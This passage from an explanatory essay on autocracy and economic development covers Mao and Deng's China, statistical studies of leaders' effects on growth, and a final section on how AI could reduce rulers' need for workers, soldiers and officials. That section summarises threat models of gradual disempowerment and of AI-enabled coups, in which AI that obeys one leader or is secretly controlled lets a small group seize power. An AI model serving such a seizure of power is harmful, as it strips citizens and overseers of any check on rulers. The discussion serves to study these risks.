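Mao needed the peasants, who fed the cities, grew the grain that paid for imported machinery, and were the party's main supporters. The 1960 harvest was poor partly because many of them were too weak to work. There is also no sign that he launched the campaign to enrich himself. The weak form of the claim allows for a ruler destroying people he needs, as it did in Leopold's Congo. This may happen if he doesn't know, or won't believe, what is happening to them.

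### India had no such famine, but more people died in ordinary years

India was about as poor as China in the early 1950s and has had no comparable famine since independence in 1947. The economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen credit its newspapers and opposition parties, which made it politically dangerous for governments to ignore a failed harvest. Governments responded by paying people to work on public projects so they could buy food.

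But India had a higher death rate than China in ordinary years. Around 1981, it was about 12 per thousand people a year, compared with 7 in China. With China's death rate, India would have had about 3.3 million fewer deaths a year. At that pace, the extra deaths would reach 29.5 million, one of the higher estimates of the famine's toll, in less than nine years. The comparison is rough, because the gap was not always this wide and the two populations differed in age.

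Mao's government sent basic health workers to the villages and distributed food widely outside the famine years. Life expectancy rose from the low 40s to the high 60s before the economy took off. Hundreds of millions outside the inner circle gained from this, which counts against the strong claim that dictatorship benefits only the inner circle. These gains did not require a dictatorship, though, since the Indian state of Kerala achieved a similar life expectancy under elected governments.

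### The reforms after 1978

After Mao died, other leaders pushed aside his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, and Deng Xiaoping became the most powerful man in China. The first big reform let families farm their own plots, deliver a fixed quota and keep the rest. If 30 families shared a harvest equally and one grew an extra 300 kg by working harder, it would keep only 10 kg of the extra. Under the new system, it could keep all 300 kg. Farmers in the village of Xiaogang had secretly divided up their land in 1978, and the provincial leader protected such experiments before Beijing approved them. The government later allowed private firms, foreign investment and much more trade.

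The share of Chinese people in extreme poverty, living on less than $1.90 a day, fell from about 88% in 1981 to less than 1% in 2018. According to the World Bank, China accounts for almost three quarters of the fall in extreme poverty worldwide since 1981. Spending by the poorest households grew by about 6% a year for almost forty years, to about nine times its starting level. Richer households gained even faster for most of that time, so inequality also rose. *Reconciling the Conflicting Narratives on Poverty in China* (Chen and Ravallion, 2021) found substantial progress even with poverty lines that rise as the country gets richer.

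By contrast, *Capitalist reforms and extreme poverty in China* (2023) measures poverty by whether people could afford basic goods at the prices they faced, and finds that it rose to a peak of 68% during the 1990s as the state stopped holding those prices down. A poverty line in dollars can miss the real benefit of subsidies and cheap rations. But a low official price doesn't help a family that can't buy more than its ration, so the paper's method may make the earlier years look better than they were.

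### How much credit the leaders deserve

If Mao's policies had kept people poor, some of the later progress came from undoing them. Ravallion (2021), in *Poverty in China since 1950*, estimated how much by using South Korea and Taiwan to represent what China might have become. All three were very poor in 1950. His method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes over time:

effect of Mao's path = change in China's poverty − change in poverty in South Korea and Taiwan.

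He attributes about two thirds of China's poverty in 1980 to the path it had taken under Mao. With a poverty rate of 88%, this implies that about 29% of people would have been poor had China not taken that path. The reformed economy took 10 to 20 years to make up the lost ground, with at least half of it recovered by 1990.

This estimate depends heavily on comparing China with South Korea and Taiwan, which were much smaller and received a great deal of American aid. Both were also autocracies for nearly all of that time, so this comparison, like the one between the two Koreas, doesn't measure the harm done by autocracy. Mao's government also left behind healthier and better-educated workers, which probably made the later growth easier.

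Deng and his colleagues deserve credit for dropping policies that many of them had helped carry out, and for letting successful local experiments spread. But farmers and workers produced the growth, and much of it became possible because the party stopped preventing it.

### Promotion, retirement and family fortunes

The party also gave local officials a reason to pursue economic growth. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that between 1979 and 1995, leaders of provinces that grew faster were more likely to be promoted. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu later found no evidence that growth improved officials' rankings in the Central Committee, where connections to senior leaders mattered more. Such incentives can also encourage officials to lie, as they did in 1958. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that his province had faked its revenue figures for several years.

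China's 1982 constitution limited presidents to two consecutive terms. From 2002, members of the Politburo, the party's leading body, normally retired if they were 68 or older when a party congress met. These rules made it possible for Jiang Zemin to hand over to Hu Jintao, and Hu to Xi. But the restraint was incomplete. Deng never held the top party or state post, yet he helped to remove two party leaders, and in 1989 the army killed hundreds or perhaps thousands of people to end the protests centred on Tiananmen Square.

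Sharing power did not stop leaders' families from getting rich. In 2012 the New York Times traced at least $2.7 billion in assets to relatives of the premier, Wen Jiabao, whose lawyers disputed the report. The same year, Bloomberg found that Xi's extended family held investments in companies with total assets of $376 million, among other holdings, but traced none of them to Xi, his wife or his daughter. Neither investigation proved that the leaders had broken the law, but people may offer opportunities to a powerful man's relatives without being asked.

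The fortune attributed to Wen's relatives comes to about $2 for each person in China, which is tiny compared with what the average person gained from growth. But this covers only one family, and nobody has reliable figures for the whole elite.

### Xi Jinping

In March 2018 China's parliament abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2. The presidency carries little power, and the post of party leader never had a formal limit, but the vote signalled that Xi meant to stay. He began a third term as party leader in 2022, aged 69, and filled the top positions with allies.

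Xi's anti-corruption campaign opened more than four million cases in its first ten years. Corruption was widespread, so many of the accused were probably guilty, but the campaign also removed potential rivals. The purges later reached people Xi himself had promoted, including a foreign minister and a defence minister who were removed in 2023. The party expelled nine senior officers in October 2025, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general.

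Several of Xi's policies went badly. His government kept COVID-19 deaths very low for almost three years, but it relied on long lockdowns, then abruptly dropped the controls in December 2022, when many old people were not fully vaccinated. One study estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in the next two months, far above the official count. Per person, that is still less than half as many deaths as the United States had during the pandemic. In 2020 and 2021, sudden restrictions on technology and private tutoring companies wiped out more than $1 trillion in share value. Limits on borrowing by property developers helped set off a housing slump that was still going on in 2025.

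China also shows signs of the old information problem. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the new virus. After youth unemployment reached a record 21.3% in June 2023, the government stopped publishing the figure for several months, then resumed with a new method. Officially, the economy grew by 5% in both 2024 and 2025, but the research firm Rhodium Group put growth in 2024 at 2.4% to 2.8%.

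Not all of the slowdown is Xi's fault. Growth in South Korea and Japan also slowed as they became richer, and China's workforce is shrinking largely because of low birth rates that predate him. Much of the debt and overbuilding also began before he took office. China has also become the leading producer of electric cars, batteries and solar panels. *Reflections on Poverty Reduction in China* (2021) notes that Xi made ending rural poverty a more important test of success than income per person, though most of the fall in extreme poverty happened before he came to power.

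Blattman and colleagues find that personalist autocracies have had slower economic growth than institutionalised ones, but their data end in 2010, before Xi took over. Xi has named no heir, so nobody can yet say how the next succession will go. Good years can also precede a disaster. China's grain harvest grew almost every year from 1949 to 1957, so an observer judging Mao just before the Great Leap Forward would have had little reason to expect a famine.

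## How often dictators leave their countries better off

Most of the rulers described so far are famous, and famous rulers are a poor guide to how countries usually fare under autocrats. Economists have therefore compared hundreds of rulers. Most of these studies measure growth in income per person, because figures exist for many countries and decades, but growth doesn't show who received the income.

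### What happens when a ruler dies

It is hard to tell whether a bad ruler caused a slump, because slumps also cause rulers to lose power. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. A heart attack is about as likely in a good year for the economy as in a bad one, so an unusual change in growth afterwards probably results from the change of leader. The study excludes assassinations, which may have economic causes. Of the 105 leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000, 57 met these conditions and had enough data.

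For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. Growth varies a lot anyway, so they asked whether it changed more than usual. If growth in a single year typically differs from a country's norm by σ, and leaders make no difference, the change between the two five-year averages has a variance of

2σ² / 5.

In these countries σ was about 6 percentage points, which gives a variance of 14.4. The actual changes had a variance about 31% larger. If the extra variance comes from differences between the old leader and the new one, then

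2 × (leader effect)² = 0.31 × 14.4, so leader effect ≈ 1.5 percentage points.

A leader one standard deviation better than average raises annual growth by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, enough to make people 16% richer after ten years than they would otherwise have been. For autocrats the estimate was 2.1 points, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Among autocrats, the effect was strong in countries without political parties and disappeared in countries with them, though these smaller groups contain few deaths.

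In Mozambique, one of the most dramatic cases, income per person shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised the land and fought a rebel movement. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, his successor adopted free-market policies and sought peace with the rebels, and growth averaged 2.4% a year.

But on average, growth rose by only 0.4 points after autocrats died, which was not significantly different from the change after democratic leaders died. The 2003 draft of *Do Leaders Matter?* reported a rise of 3% after the deaths of highly autocratic leaders, but that result is not in the 2005 version. Jones and Olken's findings suggest that unrestrained rule is a gamble, since the next ruler may be much better or much worse.

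The contrast between autocrats and democrats is also fragile. Easterly and Pennings (2017), in *Shrinking dictators*, report that other researchers repeated the analysis with a later edition of the same growth data and found the opposite, that only democratic leaders affected growth. They add that the original sample had only 22 deaths of democratic leaders, so it could easily have missed an effect.

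### Counting good and bad autocrats

While Jones and Olken tested whether rulers matter, Rizio and Skali tried to count the good and bad ones. Their paper, *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, uses data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. They divided 1,268 leaders into five groups of about equal size, ranked by average growth while in office.

| Growth under the leader | Share of democratic leaders | Share of autocrats |
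|---|---|---|
| Slowest fifth | 14% | 27% |
| Second slowest | 19% | 21% |
| Middle | 23% | 17% |
| Second fastest | 23% | 17% |
| Fastest fifth | 21% | 18% |

Autocrats were nearly twice as likely as democratic leaders to be in the slowest-growing group, and slightly less likely to be in the fastest. Growth averaged 1.1% a year under autocrats and 2.0% under democratic leaders. The average autocrat stayed for nine years, so incomes would have been about 10% higher when he left than when he took power, which passes the before-and-after test. At the democratic leaders' average rate, they would have risen by about 20% over the same period.

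Some rulers have good records because they were lucky. Rizio and Skali therefore tested whether growth under each of 661 autocrats was so far from the average for all countries and years that luck was an unlikely explanation. Even if no ruler had any effect on growth, their cut-off would place 2.5% of rulers in the good group and 2.5% in the bad group by chance.

| | Expected by chance | Found |
|---|---|---|
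| Autocrats with unusually high growth | 2.5%, or about 17 | 3.3%, or about 22 |
| Autocrats with unusually low growth | 2.5%, or about 17 | 6.8%, or about 45 |

Chance could easily account for 22 good autocrats instead of 17, but not for 45 bad ones. The pattern was similar among the 189 autocrats who ruled for more than ten years, of whom about 4 oversaw unusually high growth and about 11 unusually low growth.

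More or fewer than 22 of the 661 autocrats may have been good for growth. The test could not distinguish the records of about 590 of them from the average, and some of those men may have helped or harmed their economies a good deal. Some of the 22 who passed may not have been good for growth, since about 17 would have passed by luck if rulers had no effect.

The test also attributes everything that happened to the economy to the ruler. Many autocracies were poor or unstable before the ruler took power, and some of the 45 may have governed countries that would have grown slowly anyway. To check this, Rizio and Skali compared growth just before and just after each of these rulers took power. Growth fell significantly when the bad ones took over, which suggests they deserve some of the blame.

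Growth under the good dictators was not significantly different from growth before them. But in two of Rizio and Skali's estimates, growth was more than 3 percentage points a year higher after the ruler arrived, with a standard error of about 3 points, so their data are consistent with either no improvement or a very large one.

They also found no autocrat who was significantly better than average at avoiding years in which income per person shrank by 2% or more, while 15% were significantly worse. The first finding is less damning than it sounds, because big slumps are uncommon and even a perfect record is hard to distinguish from luck. If slumps happened in 15% of years, a ruler with no influence on the economy would still have about a one in five chance of getting through ten years without one. The large number of autocrats with bad records is stronger evidence.

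Rizio and Skali also looked for rulers who invested in people without getting quick growth in return. They found no more autocrats with unusually high spending on health or education than would be expected by chance. Unusually low spending on education was much more common than chance would explain, occurring under 9% of the autocrats with data.

### Why most records can't be told from luck

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate the effect of each individual leader since 1950. They adapted a method that researchers use to judge schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. A teacher whose class does well may be good, or may have had an easy class, so a sensible estimate gives the teacher credit for only part of the result. For national leaders, growth in any year has three parts:

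growth = leader's effect + country's effect + luck.

Growth here means growth compared with other countries in the same region that year. In the simulations that Easterly and Pennings used to test their method, the leader's effect had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the country's effect 1 point and luck 5 points. These values are close to their estimates from real data. If we ignore the differences between countries, the share of a ruler's record that we should credit to him after *T* years in power is

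1.5² / (1.5² + 5² / T).

Suppose growth under a ruler averaged 4 points above normal. The table shows how much of that he probably contributed.

| Years in power | Share credited to him | Best estimate of his effect | Range with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | +1.2 points | −1.2 to +3.7 |
| 10 | 47% | +1.9 points | −0.2 to +4.0 |
| 20 | 64% | +2.6 points | +0.8 to +4.3 |

Even ten years of growth 4 percentage points above normal are not quite enough to establish that a ruler did any good. In the simulations, estimating a leader's effect from average growth during his rule gave errors more than twice as large as assuming that all leaders were equally good.

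A long reign reduces the effect of luck but makes it harder to separate the ruler's influence from the country's other advantages. Singapore grew fast under Lee Kuan Yew and also, somewhat less fast, under his successor. The growth could be due to Lee or to Singapore's location and institutions, but he governed for so much of the period that there isn't enough data from other leaders to tell which.

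Easterly and Pennings estimated the effect on economic growth of about 650 leaders who served at least three years and had complete data. Only about 45 had estimated effects, positive or negative, that were statistically distinguishable from zero, and several of those leaders were little known. The highest estimate was for Seretse Khama of Botswana, who won contested elections, so it is debatable whether he was an autocrat. The lowest statistically significant estimate was for Raoul Cédras, the general who overthrew Haiti's first democratically elected president. Foreign sanctions then severely damaged the economy, which shows that a leader's estimated effect can include other governments' reactions to him.

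Autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to be among the 45 leaders. Their true effects on growth seemed to vary more, but growth in their countries was also more erratic, which made those effects harder to detect. The list often changed when Easterly and Pennings used other sources of growth data. Nobody can therefore reliably say what percentage of dictators left their countries richer than another government would have.

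### Growth after a country becomes democratic

Researchers can learn more by comparing forms of government, because each group contains thousands of years of data, added up across countries, and much of the luck averages out. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues used data on countries from 1960 to 2010 to estimate that becoming democratic raises a country's income per person by about 20% over 25 years, compared with staying an autocracy.

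Countries often become democratic after a recession, and they would probably have recovered under any government. In a simple comparison, that recovery would look like an effect of democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore adjusted for income in each of the previous four years, to compare countries with similar recent income histories. They also adjusted for permanent differences between countries and for events that affected the whole world in a given year.

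### The personalist penalty

Blattman and colleagues used the same method but separated personalist autocracies from institutionalised ones. Their unadjusted figures for 176 countries from 1961 to 2010 show a large difference between the two.

| Form of government | Average yearly growth | Income after 50 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 2.40% | 3.3 times the starting level |
| Institutionalised autocracy | 2.31% | 3.1 times |
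| Personalist autocracy | 1.37% | 2.0 times |

In the adjusted comparisons, Blattman and colleagues first treated all autocracies alike and tried eight ways of deciding which countries were autocracies. Five showed a significant income penalty of 0.5% to 0.8% in the first year after a country became an autocracy, and the other three showed no significant penalty.

They then added six measures of personalist rule and used one of them with two different lists of autocracies. The table shows the first-year difference in income between personalist and institutionalised autocracies.

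| Basis for calling an autocracy personalist | Difference in income | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Offices the ruler holds and his freedom from army and party, first list | −0.99% | Yes |
| The same, second list | −1.10% | Yes |
| Experts' classification of the regime | −0.64% | No |
| Ruler's control of the party and security forces | +0.12% | No |
| Formal limits on the ruler's power | +0.06% | No |
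| Weakness of courts, legislature and other watchdogs | +0.23% | No |
| Few bodies able to veto his decisions | −0.86% | Yes |

The penalty is significant in three of the seven comparisons, and those three use only two of the six measures. In the same three comparisons, personalist autocracies also did significantly worse than democracies. Institutionalised autocracies did not differ significantly from democracies in any of the seven. Blattman and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes autocracy harms growth should also believe that the harm is concentrated in personalist regimes.

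The second row uses the list of autocracies from Acemoglu and colleagues. When Blattman and colleagues treated all the autocracies on that list alike, the penalty was 0.80%. When they separated the two types, it was 0.05% for institutionalised autocracies and 1.15% for personalist ones. Much of the benefit that Acemoglu and colleagues attribute to democracy may therefore come from getting rid of one-man rule.

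The mixed results may partly reflect how hard it is to measure personalism. The six measures are only weakly correlated, mostly at around 0.2, and they classify Mao's China inconsistently. Random errors of this kind usually make a real difference look smaller, but they don't explain results in the opposite direction. In three alternative sets of income data, personalist autocracies grew significantly faster when personalism was measured by the weakness of courts and other watchdogs.

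The estimates measure the effect of personalist rule only if, after the adjustments, nothing else that affects growth tends to change at the same time. For example, if generals foresaw a collapse in the price of copper and handed power to a strongman, income in earlier years would not yet reflect the problem, so the method would wrongly count the resulting fall in income as an effect of his rule. Blattman and colleagues accept that such results need caution.

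They also looked for ways personalist rule might slow growth. By the measure based on offices and freedom from army and party, private investment was about 4% lower in personalist than in institutionalised autocracies, and riots were more common. By the measure based on vetoes, fewer children were in school, more children died and civil war was more likely. Investors may fear that an unrestrained ruler will seize their property. But the two measures point to different channels, so the evidence doesn't settle which matters most.

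### What this means for autocracy in general

These results conflict with the view that all autocracy is bad for growth, but they give little support to the idea of the benevolent autocrat either. The autocracies that kept up with democracies were the ones in which somebody could stop the ruler, whereas admirers of the benevolent autocrat usually see his unchecked power as an advantage.

Institutionalised autocracies may still be somewhat worse than democracies. The estimated difference in the first row of the table is close to zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6% to +0.7%, which includes a penalty as large as the one for autocracies as a whole.

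Exaggerated statistics could also hide a difference. Martinez used satellite data on night lights to estimate that autocracies overstate their growth by about 35%. If that applied equally to both types of autocracy throughout the period, true growth would have been about 1.7% a year in institutionalised autocracies and 1.0% in personalist ones, against 2.4% in democracies. These figures are rough because Martinez's estimate is an average and his data cover only part of those fifty years. Blattman and colleagues found no consistent sign that the two types report their income differently, so exaggeration probably doesn't explain the gap between them.

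### Whether democracy saves children's lives

A country's economy can grow without its poorest people gaining anything, so some researchers have studied infant mortality instead. Kudamatsu (2012), in *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, used surveys in which women in 28 African countries listed all their births. A national average could improve just because a larger share of births were to richer or better-educated women, so he compared babies born to the same mother before and after her country became democratic.

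After countries became democratic in the years following the Cold War, infant mortality fell by about 12 deaths per 1,000 births, or 12% of the average. Kudamatsu found signs that the decline came from better public health services rather than higher incomes. Other changes, such as new foreign aid, may have come at the same time as elections, so democracy may not explain the whole decline.

Ross reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006). He pointed out that international comparisons often leave out autocracies with good health records because their data are missing. If four autocracies have 20, 40, 100 and 120 infant deaths per 1,000 births, their average is 70, but researchers will calculate 110 if the two with the lowest rates publish no figures. After correcting for this and other problems, Ross found that democracy had little or no effect on infant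 and child mortality. Democracies spent more on health and education, but the benefits seemed to go mainly to people with middle and high incomes.

Ross and Kudamatsu could both be right. Ross studied countries around the world, including autocracies that had already brought infant mortality down, while Kudamatsu studied a region where many earlier governments had provided very little health care. Elections may save more lives where the previous ruler neglected public health than where he had already built clinics. Kudamatsu's comparison within families is the more convincing method, but it doesn't show what would happen in a country like Singapore.

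### Whether rulers get worse with time

Olson's stationary bandit should govern better if he expects to stay, because he will collect taxes for longer. But Papaioannou and van Zanden (2015), in *The Dictator Effect*, found that growth tended to be lower the longer a ruler had been in office. One possible reason is that a ruler gradually learns which supporters he can rely on, and can then safely do less for everyone else.

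The link between how long rulers last and how fast their countries grow is hard to measure because growth also affects how long rulers last. Easterly and Pennings found that when growth was 1 percentage point lower, the chance of a change of leader that year was about half a percentage point higher. Rulers with good economic records are therefore slightly more likely to last, which should make long reigns look better than they are and a negative link harder to dismiss. But countries where rulers stay for decades may have grown slowly for other reasons.

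If rulers got steadily worse, growth should improve more when a long-serving ruler dies in office than when a newer one does. Jones and Olken found no such pattern, although 57 deaths may be too few to reveal one. Time in office doesn't seem to explain the personalist penalty, since Blattman and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for it.

### The historical cases compared

The statistical studies rarely measure which people a ruler depended on or who received the gains. The historical cases show both, but only for a few rulers.

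| Ruler | Whom he needed | Who could remove him | Main source of income | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peisistratus, Athens | Farmers and a bodyguard | Political rivals, who drove him out twice | Tax on harvests | His family and poor farmers |
| Leopold II, Congo | Armed men and forced labourers | Foreign governments and Belgium | Rubber | Leopold, shareholders and company agents |
| Mobutu, Zaire | Officials, soldiers and foreign allies | Rebels with foreign backing | Copper, cobalt and aid | Relatives and political clients |
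| Suharto, Indonesia | The army and business allies, and perhaps quiet villages | The army and mass protests | Oil and taxes | His family and allies, but also most Indonesians |
| Ben Ali, Tunisia | Security forces and foreign investors | A mass uprising | Taxes, and protected firms for the family | His relatives and some exporters |
| Moi, Kenya, before 1992 | Kalenjin officers and officials | The armed forces, though a coup attempt by air force men failed in 1982 | Taxes, loans and aid | His associates and Kalenjin districts |
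| Obiang, Equatorial Guinea | His clan, guards and foreign oil companies | Members of his clan | Oil | His family and senior officials |
| Gulf rulers | Relatives, loyal citizens and replaceable migrants | Their own relatives | Oil and gas | Citizens, and migrants much less |
| Lee, Singapore | Skilled workers, conscripts and foreign firms | His party, at least in principle | Taxes and compulsory savings | Most Singaporeans |
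| Park, South Korea | Exporters, workers, soldiers and the United States | His security chiefs, one of whom killed him | Taxes, loans and aid | Exporters and most South Koreans |
| The Kims, North Korea | Party leaders, officers and state workers | Senior officials, who never have | State industry and, until about 1990, Soviet aid | Their family and the elite |
| Mao, China | Peasants and party officials | Other party leaders, whom he purged | Grain and state industry | Survivors, through better health, but the famine killed tens of millions |
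| Deng and his successors to 2012 | Farmers, workers, firms and local officials | Other senior party leaders | Taxes and state firms | Most Chinese, and leaders' families |

Ordinary people gained most clearly under the rulers of Athens, Indonesia, Singapore, South Korea, post-Mao China and, if they were citizens, the Gulf states. Outside the Gulf, these rulers depended at least partly on people who produced more when they had a reason to work well. Chinese farmers worked harder once they could keep the extra grain, and Singapore could not have attracted foreign manufacturers with untrained workers.

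But rulers sometimes harmed people whose work they needed. Leopold could force villagers to collect rubber, and Mao took grain from peasants he needed. People also sometimes gained under rulers who were hard to remove. Deng's colleagues could restrain him to some extent, but Park repeatedly purged the men best placed to overthrow him, and South Korea still grew rapidly.

The table is weaker evidence than a random sample of rulers, because most of these rulers became famous for unusually good or bad results. Hindsight may also have shaped the column on whom each ruler needed. For example, someone who knew only that Obiang governed a small country with a history of coups might have guessed that he would need to share the oil money widely to survive.

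## How AI could change a ruler's need for other people

Every ruler described so far needed other people. Even Obiang, who needed almost nobody outside his clan, relied on relatives to command his troops and on foreign engineers to pump his oil. Powerful AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work rulers now need people for, could in principle take over all of these jobs. If people benefit less when rulers need them less, as the weak form of the claim predicts, most people could lose a great deal. Much depends on which jobs AI takes over, and it is much closer to replacing informers than soldiers.

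### Workers and taxpayers

AI could replace workers only if it did their jobs for less money, with robots doing the physical work. As of October 2026, AI systems can complete some software and office tasks that take a skilled person many hours, but people still choose the tasks and check much of the result. Robots can't yet do most of what farmers, nurses and builders do, so no government could manage without its workforce.

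Workers could become less important to a government without becoming poorer. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) finds that wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, provided that markets are competitive. If the share falls because companies have gained market power, wages are likely to fall too. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, quote a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can collect by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

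maximum = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, which includes AI, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to taxes. In the table's scenario, ε is 0.5, and AI makes an economy ten times larger while workers' share of income falls from 60% to 10%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total wages | 60 | 100 |
| Most the government can collect by taxing work | 46 | 95 |
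| The same, as a share of GDP | 46% | 9.5% |

Workers earn two thirds more in total, and the government can collect about twice as much from them. But the government no longer depends on them, because a 25% tax on the other 900 would bring in 225.

A government can ignore its workers in this way only if it can tax AI income. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies can avoid tax by shifting their profits to low-tax countries. They propose taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for, in the country where people use the AI. A 10% tax on $1 million of AI services would raise $100,000 for that country, even if the company and its computers were abroad. This would help poor countries that have no large AI companies. It would also give their rulers an income that depends less on their people's work.

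### Soldiers, officials and informers

Soldiers and police can hurt a ruler by refusing orders or attacking him. Mobutu's unpaid army did not defend him, and Park's own intelligence chief shot him. To remove this danger, AI would have to guard buildings, control crowds and fight without relying on anyone who could refuse. Armies now use large numbers of drones, and AI helps choose some of their targets, but people still build, supply and repair the drones.

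A ruler who replaced 100,000 soldiers with machines would depend on the engineers who kept the machines running. There would be fewer engineers than soldiers, but they would be harder to replace, and in selectorate theory supporters who are hard to replace can demand more for their loyalty. The ruler would need the engineers' loyalty until AI could do their work too.

To replace officials, AI would have to assess taxes, issue permits and check that others had carried out orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that a ruler might prefer AI to officials because, if he could control it, it would not take bribes or build a power base of its own. The public might gain too. Mobutu's officials demanded bribes at every level, and Mao's hid failed harvests that software could now detect in satellite images.

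Governments already use AI to process documents and pick out cases for investigation. People usually make the final decision, but they may not restrain anyone. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six policing, welfare and military systems in countries including the Netherlands, Israel and China, and found that human oversight could become meaningless when users followed the rules poorly. A ruler no longer has to persuade an official who approves whatever the computer suggests.

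AI has come further in replacing informers than in replacing the other people a ruler needs. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers to watch about 16 million people. A government can now do much of that watching with cameras, phone records and face recognition.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, tested whether this works. It matched reports of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with local governments' purchases of facial recognition. Purchases rose in the months after unrest. To test whether the technology then reduced unrest, the paper compared how places responded to weather that favours protest. Such weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. Those places may have differed in other ways, though, such as having better-trained police.

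Surveillance cameras didn't prevent people in many Chinese cities from protesting against COVID-19 lockdowns in November 2022. Police used phone data to trace some of the protesters afterwards, but the government dropped most of its COVID-19 controls the next month. Surveillance also doesn't solve the dictator's information problem. If frightened people praise a ruler online, an AI that learns from their posts will overestimate his popularity.

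### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare income from AI to income from oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people provide taxes and profits or can threaten their power. A government funded by oil has less reason to invest in people. In their view, AI that replaced human labour would remove the reason to do so across the whole economy, so governments would stop paying for schools and companies would stop paying wages. Drago and Laine expect this "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the resource curse, because oil still requires some workers and eventually runs out.

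Drago and Laine's historical premise is that countries rich in natural resources treat their people worse. The record only partly supports this. Oil seems to have helped some autocrats stay in power since about 1980, but Gulf citizens live well. They acknowledge this variation and cite a comparison by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout.

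| Child deaths per 1,000 births | 1971 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

These figures also contradict Irwin and colleagues, who write that most people in oil states such as Oman live in abject poverty.

Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's welfare spending to its rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who makes concessions under such a threat can withdraw them later, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones would make revolt much harder. Their reply is strong because fear of revolt also best explains the Gulf rulers' largest payments to their citizens. But it depends on security forces that need very few people, which no ruler has yet.

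The argument depends less on the resource curse than Drago and Laine suggest. Unlike oil, AI could change how much a school adds to output. If software could do the work pupils would later do for almost nothing, a school that now adds $400 a year might add only $20, and a ruler who taxed that output at 25% would gain $5 instead of $100. So even if the resource curse is mild or non-existent, that wouldn't show that AI is harmless.

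AI also differs from oil in ways that make its owners less secure. Oil keeps most of its value in the ground, but an AI model can lose its value within months if a competitor releases a better one. The model's owner also has to keep paying for chips, electricity and research. These differences would weaken the comparison with oil for as long as competition continues and the research needs people.

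Drago and Laine support their case with the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large parts of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. But Rome's legions also fought with iron, and Milanovic and colleagues estimate that Rome's extraction ratio under the emperors was about 75%. Soldiers had some bargaining power when a ruler needed many of them, but this evidently did not guarantee the public a large share.

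### Gradual disempowerment

The intelligence curse starts when powerful people stop investing in everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could also leave the powerful with little control. People influence economies and governments directly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because these systems can't run without them. US workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. As AI takes over the work, people's indirect influence disappears and their direct influence weakens.

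AI could replace human managers and officials without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human managers loses customers to faster competitors, and a government that keeps human analysts may fall behind its rivals. Companies that profit from automation then lobby for laws that allow more of it. Ministers ask AI for advice, AI drafts the laws, and elections continue but have little effect.

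Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

This argument relies on the claim that governments gave people schools and political rights because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Several cases fit, including Belgium, which gave all men the vote after a general strike, and Singapore, which trained workers whom foreign manufacturers wanted to hire. But being needed didn't protect the Congolese from Leopold or Chinese peasants from Mao. Kulveit and colleagues also write that past systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. North Korea is a counterexample so far, since the Kims still rule three decades after the famine.

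The treatment of pensioners is a stronger objection. Most pensioners no longer work, yet rich democracies spend roughly 8% of GDP on public pensions. Pensioners' votes seem to protect them even though governments don't need their labour. A defender of the argument can reply that workers support pensions because they expect to draw one, and that pensioners rely on judges and civil servants, who are themselves workers. Nobody has seen a democracy in which almost all adults were economically unnecessary, so we can't tell from the record whether votes would be enough to protect them.

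### Seizing power with few helpers

Both of these processes would take years, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could also take power suddenly. Today's plotters need soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. If AI did their jobs and obeyed only one leader, or was secretly controlled by a few people, soldiers and officials could no longer stop a coup by refusing to help. The leaders of an AI project might have a further advantage if nobody else could use equally capable systems.

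The premise that refusals stop coups has good support. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but troops did not storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within days. But past coups often needed few active participants. 80,000 Hours points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they persuaded other forces not to intervene. AI might therefore make less difference in fragile autocracies, where coups are already fairly easy, than in mature democracies, where they almost never happen.

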